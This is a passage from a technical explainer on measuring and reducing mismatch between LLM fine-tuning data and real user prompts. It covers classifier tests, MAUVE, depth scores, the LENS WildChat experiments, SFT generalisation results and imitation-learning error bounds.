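With 1,000 test prompts, the accuracy of guessing has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so it would exceed about 52.6% only one time in twenty. In the three-request example, a classifier that sees only the type of request does best by labeling short questions "training" and everything else "production". It correctly labels 80% of training prompts and 50% of production prompts, or 65% overall. The best achievable accuracy is always ½ + TV/2, so 65% corresponds to a TV of 0.3.

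Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the test on papers from a machine-learning conference. With 216 test examples, it distinguished papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning in every trial. When both samples were papers on Bayesian methods, it detected a difference in 0.2% of trials.

The classifier's output also provides an estimate of the importance weight. Let f(x) be its estimated probability that prompt x came from production. As *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) explains, the ratio of the two distributions equals the classifier's odds multiplied by a known constant:

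q(x)/p(x) = [f(x) / (1 − f(x))] × (number of training prompts / number of production prompts)

Estimating the ratio directly, without estimating either distribution, is called density-ratio estimation. With equal numbers of prompts from each distribution, a perfect classifier would give tool tasks a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91. The odds are then 10, which is the correct weight. If the classifier were overconfident and gave 0.95, the weight would be 19. The classifier therefore needs well-calibrated probabilities as well as high accuracy.

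A developer can also use these probabilities to find where the sets differ. The prompts with the highest f(x) show what production contains that the training data lack, and those with the lowest f(x) show the reverse.

Accuracy can be misleading when the samples are unequal in size. If training prompts outnumber production prompts nine to one, a classifier that always answers "training" is 90% accurate. One that also recognizes tool tasks reaches only 90.2%, even though the distributions are as far apart as before. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) suggests adjusting the classifier's cut-off. Taking equal samples also solves the problem.

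The test has other weaknesses. The developer has to hold back some data for testing, and accuracy is a coarse statistic, so *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) considers the method unsuitable for small datasets. A classifier can also succeed by detecting trivial differences. If the developer replaced names with placeholders in the training data but not in the production sample, a classifier could separate many of the prompts by the placeholders alone. The resulting weights would be extreme and nearly useless.

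### MAUVE

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, developed a score for comparing machine-written text with human-written text. Researchers have since applied it to prompts. The calculation has five steps:

1. Turn each text in the two samples into an embedding.
2. Pool the embeddings and divide them into clusters with k-means. The default is 500 clusters.
3. Count the share of each sample in each cluster, which gives two histograms, p and q.
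4. Form mixtures r = λp + (1 − λ)q for values of λ between 0 and 1, and calculate KL(q‖r) and KL(p‖r) for each mixture.
5. Plot exp(−c·KL(q‖r)) against exp(−c·KL(p‖r)), where c is a scaling constant, usually 5. The score is the area under this curve.

The divergences stay finite because each mixture contains everything found in either sample. A score of 1 means the histograms are identical, and lower scores mean they differ more. If the three request types in the example were the clusters, the score would be about 0.81. A different c would change this number but not MAUVE's ranking of several datasets.

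The curve reflects two kinds of mismatch: requests that users send but the training data lack, and training examples unlike anything users send. The area combines them into one number, so a developer can't tell from it which kind is responsible. The developer can go back to the histograms and read prompts from the clusters with the largest gaps, but this amounts to counting prompts by category without having names for the categories.

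The follow-up paper *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2022) recommends using at least 1,000 texts from each source. Smaller samples tend to produce higher scores, which makes two sets look more alike than they are. The paper also recommends comparing scores rather than relying heavily on any one value. MAUVE can suggest which of two training mixes is closer to production, but a score of 0.8 has no fixed meaning across projects.

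Text length is a bigger problem for prompts. The 2022 paper found that MAUVE could capture differences between texts of at least 256 tokens, and preferably 512, but sometimes missed them in shorter texts. Prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M and Alpaca are much shorter on average, so many prompt comparisons use texts shorter than MAUVE's developers recommend.

### The depth-based Δ-score

Seegmiller and Preum (2023), in *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings*, proposed a measure of how typical one set's texts are of another set. It starts with the depth of a text x within a collection F:

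D(x, F) = 2 − average distance from x to the texts in F

The distance between two embeddings is usually cosine distance, which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions. A typical text is close to many others and has high depth, while an unusual one has low depth.

Let F be the training set, X a random training prompt and Y a random production prompt. The Δ-score, which the 2023 paper called Q, is:

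Δ = Pr[D(X, F) ≤ D(Y, F)]

For each production prompt, the developer finds the fraction of training prompts that are no more typical of the training set than it is, then averages these fractions to get a score. A score of 0.5 means that production prompts are as typical of the training set as its own prompts are. A lower score means that they tend to be less typical.

To choose a sample size, Seegmiller and Preum first computed a score of 0.41 using 5,000 texts each from a human-written and a synthetic dataset. They then repeatedly estimated the score from smaller samples, and with 500 texts from each dataset, the estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.009.

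The Δ-score can completely miss a large shift. If a training set is half coding and half creative writing, and the two halves are equally tightly grouped, a coding prompt is about as deep as a writing prompt. If production is then entirely coding, the Δ-score is still about 0.5, even though the total variation distance between training and production is 0.5.

Depth may be more useful for finding examples to read. In their later study of user prompts, Seegmiller and Preum paired training prompts from the deepest 10% with later or otherwise different prompts from the shallowest 10%, and examined 90 pairs by hand to see what had changed.

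### Perplexity and shared wording

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln P(token | preceding tokens))

A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. To compare prompt sets, a developer fine-tunes a model on training prompts and measures its perplexity on production prompts. The WildChat team used much the same method to test how well each public dataset predicted the others.

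High perplexity on production requests can reveal unfamiliar languages, formats or subjects. But some text, such as lists of names, is hard to predict however much of it the training data contain, while standard forms are easy to predict even if the model rarely saw them. The developer should therefore compare the result with perplexity on held-out training prompts. Perplexity on production requests cannot detect training examples that have no counterpart in production.

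Pretraining makes perplexity even less sensitive, since a model may easily predict a kind of prompt that never appeared in its fine-tuning data. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that this is why perplexity barely distinguished shifted prompts from random samples in their study. Their published perplexities are around 0.01, but this formula cannot give a value below 1, so they were presumably rescaled.

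N-gram measures compare the wording of texts by counting the sequences of n tokens they share. BLEU, a score developed for machine translation, calculates the share of one text's n-grams that appear in another, usually for lengths of one to four. It takes the geometric mean of those shares and applies a penalty for short texts. This is a quick way to detect copied prompts and repeated templates, but it misses paraphrases such as "Shorten this email" and "make my message more concise", which share no words. It can also score two prompts as similar because they share a long template, even when their tasks are quite different.

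### Baselines from random splits

These scores mean little until the developer knows what two samples from the same source would score. To find out, the developer can split one dataset at random into two samples of the size used in the real comparison, calculate the score, and repeat this many times. The range of results shows how large a difference chance alone can produce.

Seegmiller and Preum measured this baseline with 72 pairs of random samples from WildChat's English prompts. The average MAUVE score was 0.96 and the average Δ-score was 0.50, both close to the values for identical distributions, but the average BLEU score was only 0.57. Without the baseline, a BLEU score of 0.57 between training and production data could look like evidence of a serious mismatch.

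Category counts also need a baseline, particularly when there are many categories. Suppose 500 kinds of request are equally common and a developer draws two samples of 1,000 prompts from the same source. The total variation distance between the samples will average about 0.39, which is larger than the real difference in the three-request example. With only the three categories in that example, the average would be below 0.02.

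Splitting the data in half by user, rather than randomly by prompt, gives a fairer baseline if the training and production samples come from different people. One user may send hundreds of prompts from the same template, and a random split by prompt will put some in each half, making the halves look unusually alike.

#### Rare requests

A score can be stable even when the sample contains no examples of an important kind of request. If a kind of request makes up a fraction q of production, the chance that n random prompts include none of it is (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none, and the developer needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

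Estimating a task's share of the training data accurately takes a large sample. If tool tasks make up 2% of the training data, a random sample of 1,000 examples will usually give an estimate between about 1.1% and 2.9%. Even if the developer knew that tool tasks made up exactly 20% of production requests, the estimated importance weight (the production share divided by the training share) could be anywhere from about 7 to 18.

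The same limit applies to classifiers. If a new kind of request makes up 4% of production and none of the training data, and nothing else differs, a classifier can tell the two apart with at most 52% accuracy. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a test at the usual 5% significance level would detect this difference about 35% of the time with 1,000 test prompts and 88% of the time with 5,000. A developer who suspects that a kind of request is missing will do better by searching for it directly.

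### How the embedding decides which differences count

MAUVE and the Δ-score can detect only differences that the embeddings represent. Clustering then discards any differences between texts in the same cluster. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) shows that the KL divergence between the cluster distributions can therefore never exceed the divergence between the text distributions.

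That paper also tested how changes to human-written articles affected the scores. With GPT-2 embeddings, removing every "a", "an" and "the" made almost no difference, but removing all common function words made the text look completely different. The clusters reflected topic reasonably well only when the researchers built them from data in which topic was a main difference. A developer who assumes that embeddings mainly measure subject matter could easily misread a score.

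Researchers disagree about how much the choice of embedding matters for MAUVE. Pillutla and colleagues found that embeddings from GPT-2 and RoBERTa, another language model, ranked text generators almost identically. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) found that the choice strongly affected whether MAUVE detected deliberately introduced errors. These results are compatible because the first test compared generators of clearly different quality, which many embeddings can distinguish, while the second tested for specific faults. Looking for a particular gap in a training set seems closer to the second case.

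The choice of embedding model can change the conclusion drawn from the Δ-score. Seegmiller and Preum embedded the prompts with the models they were studying. On the same comparisons between earlier and later prompts, the average Δ-score was 0.50 with Llama 3 8B, which suggests no shift, and 0.40 with Qwen2.5 14B, which suggests a clear one. MAUVE gave similar averages with both models, 0.51 and 0.55.

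Some embedding models also cut off long texts. *ACTG-ARL* lists several common ones that by default read only the first 75 to 256 tokens, less than the average user turn in WildChat. If a user pastes a long document and puts the instruction at the end, the embedding may not include the instruction. The same paper found that weaker embedding models can inflate MAUVE scores. It is therefore worth repeating a comparison with at least two embedding models and checking that each reads the whole prompt.

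### Whether the difference matters

With enough data, a test can detect a difference too small to affect anyone. With 100,000 test prompts, a classifier accuracy of 51% is more than six standard deviations above chance, but the two sets may still be almost the same.

To know whether a difference matters, the developer also needs the model's failure rate e(x) on each kind of request. If those rates are the same in both settings, then:

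production error − training error = Σ [q(x) − p(x)] · e(x)

If the model failed on 10% of every kind of request, a total variation distance of 0.30 would not change its overall failure rate. If failure rates differed, a shift towards easier requests would lower the overall rate. The change cannot exceed the total variation distance multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest failure rates. In the example, this limit is 0.30 × (40% − 5%), or 10.5 percentage points, and the actual increase was 6.9 points.

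Distance alone can be a poor guide to how much a shift hurts performance. In Seegmiller and Preum's study, models lost far more comparisons under a shift between user groups than under a shift over time, although the user groups were slightly more alike than the time periods as measured by MAUVE.

A better predictor would account for what the model can already do. Rafiei, Heisler and colleagues attempted this in *Do LLMs Align with My Task?* (2025) for models that translate questions into SQL, a database query language. They removed table and column names from the queries, compared the remaining n-grams using KL divergence, and converted the result into an alignment score from 0 to 1. They then divided the training set's alignment with the target queries by that of the untuned model's output. A ratio above 1 suggests that fine-tuning could help.

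The training set of BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark, had an alignment of 0.74 with the benchmark's evaluation queries. That was 1.5 times the alignment of the untuned CodeLlama 7B (0.49) and 1.1 times that of the untuned Qwen2.5-Coder 14B (0.67). After fine-tuning on BIRD, CodeLlama's alignment rose by 0.14 and Qwen's fell by 0.01. The training set was equally far from the target for both models, but only CodeLlama had much to learn from it. Across their experiments, Rafiei and colleagues found substantial accuracy gains when alignment was high and little or no gain when it was low.

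This approach is harder to apply to a general assistant because it requires correct answers for the target requests, and because essays and advice lack the formal structure of SQL queries. For most assistants, the developer has to examine the model's answers to production requests, for example by replaying recorded conversations.

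## What happens when instruction data come from different users

A direct way to test how much a mismatch harms a model's answers is to fine-tune one copy on requests from the people who will use it and another on requests from other people, then compare the two. Seegmiller and Preum ran this test on a large scale, and the models trained on other people's requests lost most of the comparisons. Knowing how supervised fine-tuning (SFT) weights different kinds of request helps in judging what this result means for real products.

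### How SFT divides its effort

SFT adjusts a model's parameters to make the chosen answers more probable. Rafiei and colleagues give the standard formula for the loss, the quantity that training minimises. It is an average over the N training examples:

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(token t of answer i | prompt i and the earlier tokens of answer i)

Each update uses the gradient of this loss, which gives the direction of change that affects the loss most. Because the loss is an average over examples, so is the gradient, and one can group its terms by kind of request:

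gradient = Σ p(x) · g(x)

Here g(x) is the average gradient from examples of kind x, and p(x) is that kind's share of the training data. To minimise the loss on production requests, the developer would need to replace p(x) with q(x), that kind's share of production requests.

In the earlier example, tool tasks make up 2% of the training data and 20% of production requests, so they get a tenth of the weight they should have. If a developer trains on 10,000 examples with this mix in random batches of four, about 92% of the updates include no tool task. If the data contain no tool tasks, the sum has no term for them. Because all kinds of request share the same parameters, the model's behavior on tool tasks then depends on its pretraining and on the side effects of other updates, which can help or hurt.

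Counting examples gives only a rough idea of their influence, because longer answers contribute more tokens to the loss. If short questions had answers of 100 tokens, editing requests 400 and tool tasks 1,000, tool tasks would supply about 12% of the answer tokens from 2% of the examples. Some training software averages the loss within each answer first, which removes this advantage. Tokens that the model already predicts confidently contribute little gradient, so a rare and difficult kind of request can have more influence per example than a common and easy one, at least until the model improves at it.

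### The LENS experiments

Seegmiller and Preum call their method LENS, for LLM Evaluation under Natural prompt Shift. They started with WildChat, the public log from two free chatbots. They used a version that excludes toxic conversations and messages containing personal information. They kept the opening English prompts and dropped exact duplicates, which left about 479,000 prompts. Every model in the study learned from the answers OpenAI's models had originally given to these prompts.

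They then created three kinds of shift:

- Time: They sorted the prompts by date and divided them into 12 equal parts, which they call months. They trained models on prompts up to one month and tested them on a later one, in 64 settings.
- User group: They treated each IP address as a user and grouped users by when they first appeared (early, middle or late) and how many prompts they sent per day (low, medium or high). Late, low-volume users supplied too little data. The other eight groups gave 56 settings, each with one group for training and another for testing.
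- Place: They used nine locations, including California, Massachusetts, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, which gave 72 settings.

In each of these 192 settings, the study compared the model with an "oracle", a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on data from the target group or place. For the time settings, the oracle's data ran from the start of the log through the target month. Both models had the same number of training examples (10,000 for time and user group, 5,000 for place), and none of the oracle's examples were test prompts. With 27 shifted training sets and three base models (Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3 8B), the study covered 81 models.

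For 100 test prompts in each setting, GPT-4o picked the better of the two answers or marked a tie. This gave 57,600 comparisons across the three base models. The table shows the averages and the MAUVE scores, which measure similarity using clustering, with 1 meaning identical.

| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
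| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random samples, for comparison | 0.96 | | | |

The percentages don't quite add up to 100, perhaps because some of the judge's verdicts were unusable. The three base models' loss rates differed by less than 5 percentage points on each kind of shift. In the time settings, models tended to lose more often as the gap between training and test data grew.

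### What the loss rates mean

Across all settings, the models lost 73% of comparisons, which Seegmiller and Preum describe in their abstract as a large performance drop. The loss rate measures how often a model's answer was judged worse, not how much worse it was. If the oracle's answers deserved 7.1 out of 10 on every prompt and the other model's deserved 7.0, a perfect judge would report a 100% loss rate for a difference of about 1%. The gap in LENS could be much larger than that, but its size can't be determined from loss rates.

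#### Time

Excluding ties, the models trained on older data lost just under 55% of comparisons, which is close enough to even that bias in the AI judge could matter. AI judges sometimes favor whichever answer comes first, and Seegmiller and Preum don't say whether they swapped the order. They also didn't compare pairs of models trained on random samples, which would have shown how large such a bias was. But the losses grew with the time gap, which a fixed preference for one position wouldn't cause, so part of the effect is probably real.

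The time comparison may also understate the effect of old data, because the two training sets cover overlapping periods. This is an inference from the study's design that Seegmiller and Preum did not test. For example, when a model trained on months 0–3 was tested on month 7, its oracle was trained on a random sample from months 0–7. About half of the oracle's examples therefore came from months 0–3, and only about an eighth came from month 7. Even so, the Qwen2.5 7B oracle won 53% of these comparisons and tied 15%. An oracle trained only on month 7 might have won more. The comparison is still useful in practice, because developers usually add new logs to old ones.

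#### User groups and places

The user-group and place results are much more lopsided. The models for each pair of groups were compared twice, once on each group's prompts. If California's data produced a generally better model than Tokyo's, the California model would tend to win both comparisons, and the home model would win about half of all comparisons on average. The home model nearly always won, so differences in the general quality of the training sets can't explain the result.

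But an 88-to-1 result is surprisingly large. OpenAI's labelers preferred InstructGPT to a model trained on the academic FLAN tasks only 78% of the time, even though the two models were trained on different prompts and answers and with different methods. People in Massachusetts and Pennsylvania who use the same free chatbot would probably need models that differ less than those two.

Repeated prompts may be part of the explanation. LENS removed exact duplicates, but if a user sends the same template 500 times with one word changed each time, all 500 versions remain. Since each user belongs to one group, near-copies of a test prompt are likely to be in the oracle's training data and absent from its opponent's. In the time settings, both models can learn from the same user's earlier prompts.

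WildChat has many such prompts. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found in *AI Fiction in the Wild* that 34% of WildChat's English conversations involved requests for fiction, and that 2% of the users who asked for fiction produced over 80% of those conversations. Among users with at least two fiction conversations, on average 42% of a user's opening prompts were repeats or near-repeats. The figure was 69% for the most active 2% and 85% for the ten most prolific. One user began almost the same story thousands of times over several months. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, the fiction share fell from 34% to 7.1%. These rates include exact duplicates and toxic conversations, so LENS's data probably contain less repetition.

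Seegmiller and Preum's examples suggest that a few people may have written much of the data from a location. They picked prompts that were especially typical of each training set, and both of the published Pennsylvania examples ask for a script about college sports. This looks more like one person's interest than a difference between states.

Near-copies probably don't explain the whole result, though. Suppose the oracle won every time its training data included a near-copy of the test prompt, and the other comparisons went as they did in the time settings. To cut the opponent's win rate from 37% to 2%, about 95% of the test prompts would need near-copies in that data. Even the ten most prolific fiction users didn't repeat themselves that often. The time settings are an imperfect baseline because their data overlap, but the calculation suggests that something else also helped the oracle.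 The oracle could have learned a group's favorite topics and formats more generally, or the evaluation could have a flaw.

Independent researchers could investigate this by training the oracle on some of a group's users and testing it on others. If its advantage mostly disappeared, the original result would apply to serving the same people again. That would matter to a product with loyal customers but would provide little evidence about new customers in the same city. The study's public code repository, *pkseeg/lens* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026), has a single commit and lists the code as still to come.

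#### Predicting the losses from MAUVE

MAUVE does not predict which kind of shift does the most harm. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different time periods, but models lost about twice as often when the user group changed. Prompts from different places were far less alike than prompts from different user groups, but the loss rate was almost the same. The model trained on Tokyo prompts and tested on California prompts had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average for time shifts, but it lost 77% of its comparisons, compared with 44% for time shifts. Within the time settings, MAUVE fell as losses rose, so it may be useful for following one product over time, but it isn't suited to comparing a change of users with a change of date.

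The two may also be hard to separate. When Seegmiller and Preum read pairs of prompts by hand, the later prompts tended to be longer and more explicit about format, which they thought might reflect users' growing familiarity with the models. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot during 2024 and found that similar changes came mostly from new users, who arrived with different habits, while individuals changed little. Changes across the population were about three times as large as those within individuals. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, by contrast, attributed the growth in personal use mainly to existing users. The cause may vary by product, and it affects what data a developer should collect, since new data from existing users won't represent new users.

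#### How far the results generalise

WildChat's users are an unusual population. Hicke and Tomlinson found that they most resembled Copilot's most active users. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between WildChat's mix of tasks and Copilot's was 0.26 for high-activity Copilot users and 0.34 for low-activity ones. Hicke and Tomlinson also warn that WildChat contains many requests that look automated. In a later and larger release, one template asking for image-generator prompts appears in 145,547 conversations. LENS used the first release, which has less of this traffic, but the template appears among its examples too.

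The models in LENS also differ from commercial assistants. They had 7 to 14 billion parameters and no instruction tuning before the experiment. Seegmiller and Preum trained them for one pass with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. Each model therefore learned to act as an assistant from only 5,000 or 10,000 examples, compared with more than 2 million SFT prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct. A large model with broad training would probably depend less on any one group's data. LENS provides good evidence that the choice of users can matter for small, narrowly trained models, but much weaker evidence about how much it matters for a general assistant.

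### People write differently to chatbots

A model trained on a company's own customer messages can still face a mismatch if those messages were written to human agents, because people write differently when they know they are talking to a machine. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) compared customer messages to human agents and to chatbots at Amazon. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate the messages from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. The two groups did not differ significantly in how informative, clear or emotional they were.

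The difference between messages to human agents and messages to chatbots is close to a pure covariate shift, since "paris next month. flights hotels?" calls for the same help as a polite paragraph about the same trip. Zhang and Yu fine-tuned Mistral 7B to identify what customers wanted, using about 13,000 opening messages to human agents, and tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. To reduce the mismatch, they tried adding training messages that Claude had rewritten in a terse or polished style. They also tried leaving the model unchanged and having Claude rewrite incoming messages to resemble those sent to human agents.

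| Approach | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train on original, terse and polished messages together | +2.9% |
| Train only on terse messages | −2.6% |
| Train only on polished messages | −1.8% |
| Rewrite incoming messages | −1.9% |

Zhang and Yu conclude that varied training data works better than data in a single style, even a style similar to the one people use with chatbots. But the terse model may have done poorly because the rewriting greatly exaggerated that style. In their data, real chatbot messages scored about 5% lower than messages to human agents for grammar and 1% lower for vocabulary, while the terse rewrites scored 16% and 13% lower. The terse model's poor result is therefore weak evidence against training on data that closely matches real chatbot messages.

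The mixed set also had three times as many examples as the others because it combined all three versions of each message, so some of its gain could come from the extra training. Rewriting messages as they arrive can remove details the model needs. Zhang and Yu could not release their data and report only relative changes, so it is hard to tell how many customers these differences would affect.

Replacing human transcripts with simulated ones could cause the opposite problem by making training messages more courteous than real users' messages. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found that users played by a language model were always polite and mostly formal, while real people mostly used a neutral tone.

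### Learning the training set's habits

The way mismatched examples cause errors is easier to see when answers have a strict structure, as in the SQL queries that Rafiei and colleagues studied. Their alignment ratio is above 1 when the training data are closer to the target than the untuned model is. It predicted the change in accuracy after SFT fairly well for CodeLlama models (a correlation of 0.62) and Qwen2 models (0.54), but not for the newer Qwen2.5-Coder models (0.03). Those models were already good at the task, and fine-tuning changed their accuracy by less than 1% in either direction.

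Rafiei and colleagues also looked at Gretel, another dataset, for queries that two models got right before fine-tuning on BIRD and wrong afterwards. BIRD's training queries usually return a single total, such as the sum of all investments, and seldom list a total beside each region or customer. Among the queries that Qwen 7B now got wrong, the number that listed totals this way fell from 129 to 13 after fine-tuning, while the number that returned a single total rose from 63 to 209. The model had learned from BIRD to favor single totals and used them for questions that needed something else.

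CodeLlama 7B changed in a similar way. It stopped using a form of row counting that had appeared in 141 of its original answers and switched to the form more common in BIRD. The two forms often return the same number, so this change alone wouldn't always cause an error. The researchers selected these queries because they had gone wrong, so the counts illustrate how mismatch can do harm but don't measure how often it does.

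These results agree with the gradient formula. Gretel's questions had no term in the loss, but fine-tuning on BIRD still changed the parameters that the models used to answer them. With the SQL method, a small sample of target queries (two per database for BIRD and 1% of the test set for Gretel) gave mostly the same results as the full sets. A developer could therefore use a small sample to check a specialised training set before paying to train on it.

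### When breadth can replace a close match

Developers may not need data from every group of users they hope to serve, since some evidence suggests that varied data can be enough. In an influential 2025 comparison, Chu and colleagues concluded that models memorise their training examples under supervised fine-tuning but generalise under reinforcement learning. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure to generalise and traced much of it to prompts that never varied.

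One of their two tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models on a small grid with one box, always using the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". At test time the prompt gave the commands new names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down. Qwen2.5 7B solved 98% of the puzzles with the original commands and none with the new ones.

To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a version of the game in which the prompt told the model to use numbers for the moves, but they counted only the original words as correct. The model succeeded 93% of the time, which means it was still solving the puzzles but ignoring the instruction about what to call the moves. That instruction had always been the same during training, so the model could reduce its loss without using it.

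They then gave the commands four random names in each training example and stated the names in the prompt. In the results for Qwen2.5 7B below, "worked reasoning" means that the training answers included the steps leading to each move.

| Training | Original commands | Renamed commands | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid and two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed commands | 98% | 0% | 64% | 35% | 19% |
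| Varied commands | 91% | 84–92% | 53% | 33% | 9% |
| Fixed commands, worked reasoning | 100% | 22–80% | 53% | 57% | 28% |
| Varied commands, worked reasoning | 100% | 97–100% | 74% | 58% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90% | 55–76% | 34% | 36% | 10% |

Varying the commands almost completely solved the naming problem, but scores on harder puzzles went down. Those scores improved when the training answers also included worked reasoning.

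In the second task, an arithmetic card game, training with varied values for the face cards raised Qwen's success from 23% to 71% when those cards counted as 5 in the test. When they counted as 12, a number larger than any in the training hands, success rose only from 7% to 9%. Adding worked reasoning raised it to 90%. The variety had taught the model to read the rule, but not to do arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers.

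Lin and colleagues studied only two tasks and two models, and picked the best version of each model by its average score on these same tests, so the percentages are probably a little high. Later work supports the view that SFT's reputation depends partly on the data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons differed in important ways, for example by leaving out long reasoning or training only briefly. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that a carefully mixed SFT dataset did much better than one generated entirely by a larger model. When they also gave SFT as many sampled answers as reinforcement learning had used, SFT generalised better than reinforcement learning.

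Training data must vary in the right ways, however, and adding more examples of the same kind may not achieve that. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) found a threshold in small transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained on artificial tasks that can be pictured as points on a sphere. When the training tasks covered too small a region, the models learned a specialised solution that failed elsewhere. Once the region extended about 120 degrees from its center, they learned a solution that worked across the whole sphere. Real requests don't have such a simple geometry, so nobody can work out the equivalent threshold for a chatbot from this result.

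Matching the training data closely to the target still helps when the developer knows the target. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested this in pretraining by choosing documents that resembled particular benchmarks. Choosing documents to match 39 benchmarks produced a model that also did well on a separate set of tests, but choosing documents to match those tests directly worked better. Going from one target benchmark to five brought no improvement, but performance then rose steadily as the researchers added more. Fine-tuning may behave differently, but the same trade-off seems likely when a developer can use only a fixed number of examples, because adding a new kind of request leaves fewer examples of the others.

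Varied training data are therefore most likely to replace data that closely match users' requests when the prompt contains everything the model needs and the model already has the required skill. Differences in wording, politeness and command names meet these conditions, and varied examples can teach the model which of these details matter and which to ignore. Variety is less likely to help when users need a skill the data don't teach, or when they expect something they haven't written down, such as a company's usual report format. Safety training on chats has a similar limit if the model later works as an agent, since even varied conversations may contain no actions.

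LENS did not compare a broad training set with a closely matched one, and Seegmiller and Preum say they could not investigate mixing distributions. Their time settings come closest to this comparison, because both models trained on prompts from all kinds of users. Those models lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%, while models trained on a single group or place almost never won. Broad data may have protected them, or they may have benefited from seeing the same users' earlier prompts. Training a model on a mixed set of the same size and testing it on users whose prompts were not in that set would help separate these explanations.

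## How errors build up when the training answers come from someone else

Even if the training prompts match production exactly, SFT leaves a second mismatch, in the answers. During SFT, the model predicts each token of an answer that a person or a stronger model wrote, so it always continues from that author's text. In use, it continues from its own text, which may be unlike anything in its training data if it makes a mistake early on. Comparing training prompts with production prompts cannot reveal this problem.

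### The imitation-learning bound

Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a program to copy an expert's actions, studied this problem long before today's assistants. A program that learns to drive from recordings of a good driver rarely sees how to steer back from the edge of the road, because the good driver seldom goes there. Ross and Bagnell worked out how much this can hurt the program's performance. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restated and extended the result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

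Suppose a task takes T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. A state is whatever the learner can see when it chooses its next action. For a language model, this is the prompt plus everything written so far. Let ε be how often the learner's choice differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then:

learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

The learner stays on the expert's path until its first mistake, and at each step there it has about an ε chance of making one. After that it may be in unfamiliar states, where ε doesn't measure how often it errs. At worst it incurs the full penalty on every remaining step, for at most T steps. Since the first mistake can come at any of T steps, the total extra penalty is at most about T × ε × T. For some tasks it does grow this fast.

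The second result applies when ε is the error rate in the states that the learner itself reaches. It also assumes that one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then:

learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + uTε

The second bound comes from a case where the learner acts for the first few steps and the expert finishes the task. Letting the learner act for one more step adds at most u to the cost whenever it disagrees with the expert, and repeating this for all T steps gives uTε. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, as when an agent with tools deletes the wrong file, u can be as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first.

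With a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, the chance of completing 50 steps without one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. The cost of the other 40% depends on recovery:

| Steps | Chance of no mistakes | Average failed steps with immediate recovery | Average failed steps with no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 81.8% | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 0.5 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 1.0 | 37.2 |

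Without recovery, going from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples the number of failed steps. The bound is looser, allowing 25 failed steps out of 50. From 100 steps onwards, it allows every step to fail, so it provides no useful information.

These figures are a poor forecast for any particular language model. The bound counts every departure from the expert as an error, even a harmless one such as writing "big" where the expert wrote "large". Models can also correct their own mistakes. And a 1% error rate means something very different depending on whether a step is a token, a line of reasoning or a whole message.

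Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train the learner on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the learner act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these examples to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

In DAgger, the dataset gradually fills with situations that the learner's own actions lead to. The theoretical guarantee requires an expert who is available throughout training and a strongly convex loss function, which neural networks generally don't have. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives guarantees for a version of DAgger that uses logarithmic loss, the kind SFT minimises.

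### Choosing answers that suit the model

Asking people to continue a model's half-finished answers would be slow and expensive. A cheaper option is to keep ordinary SFT but choose answers close to what the model might have written. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, proposed a method called GRAPE:

1. Collect several good answers to each prompt, from existing datasets or from several models.
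2. Calculate the probability that the untuned base model gives to each answer.
3. Keep the most probable answer and discard the others.
4. Fine-tune the base model on the chosen answers in the usual way.

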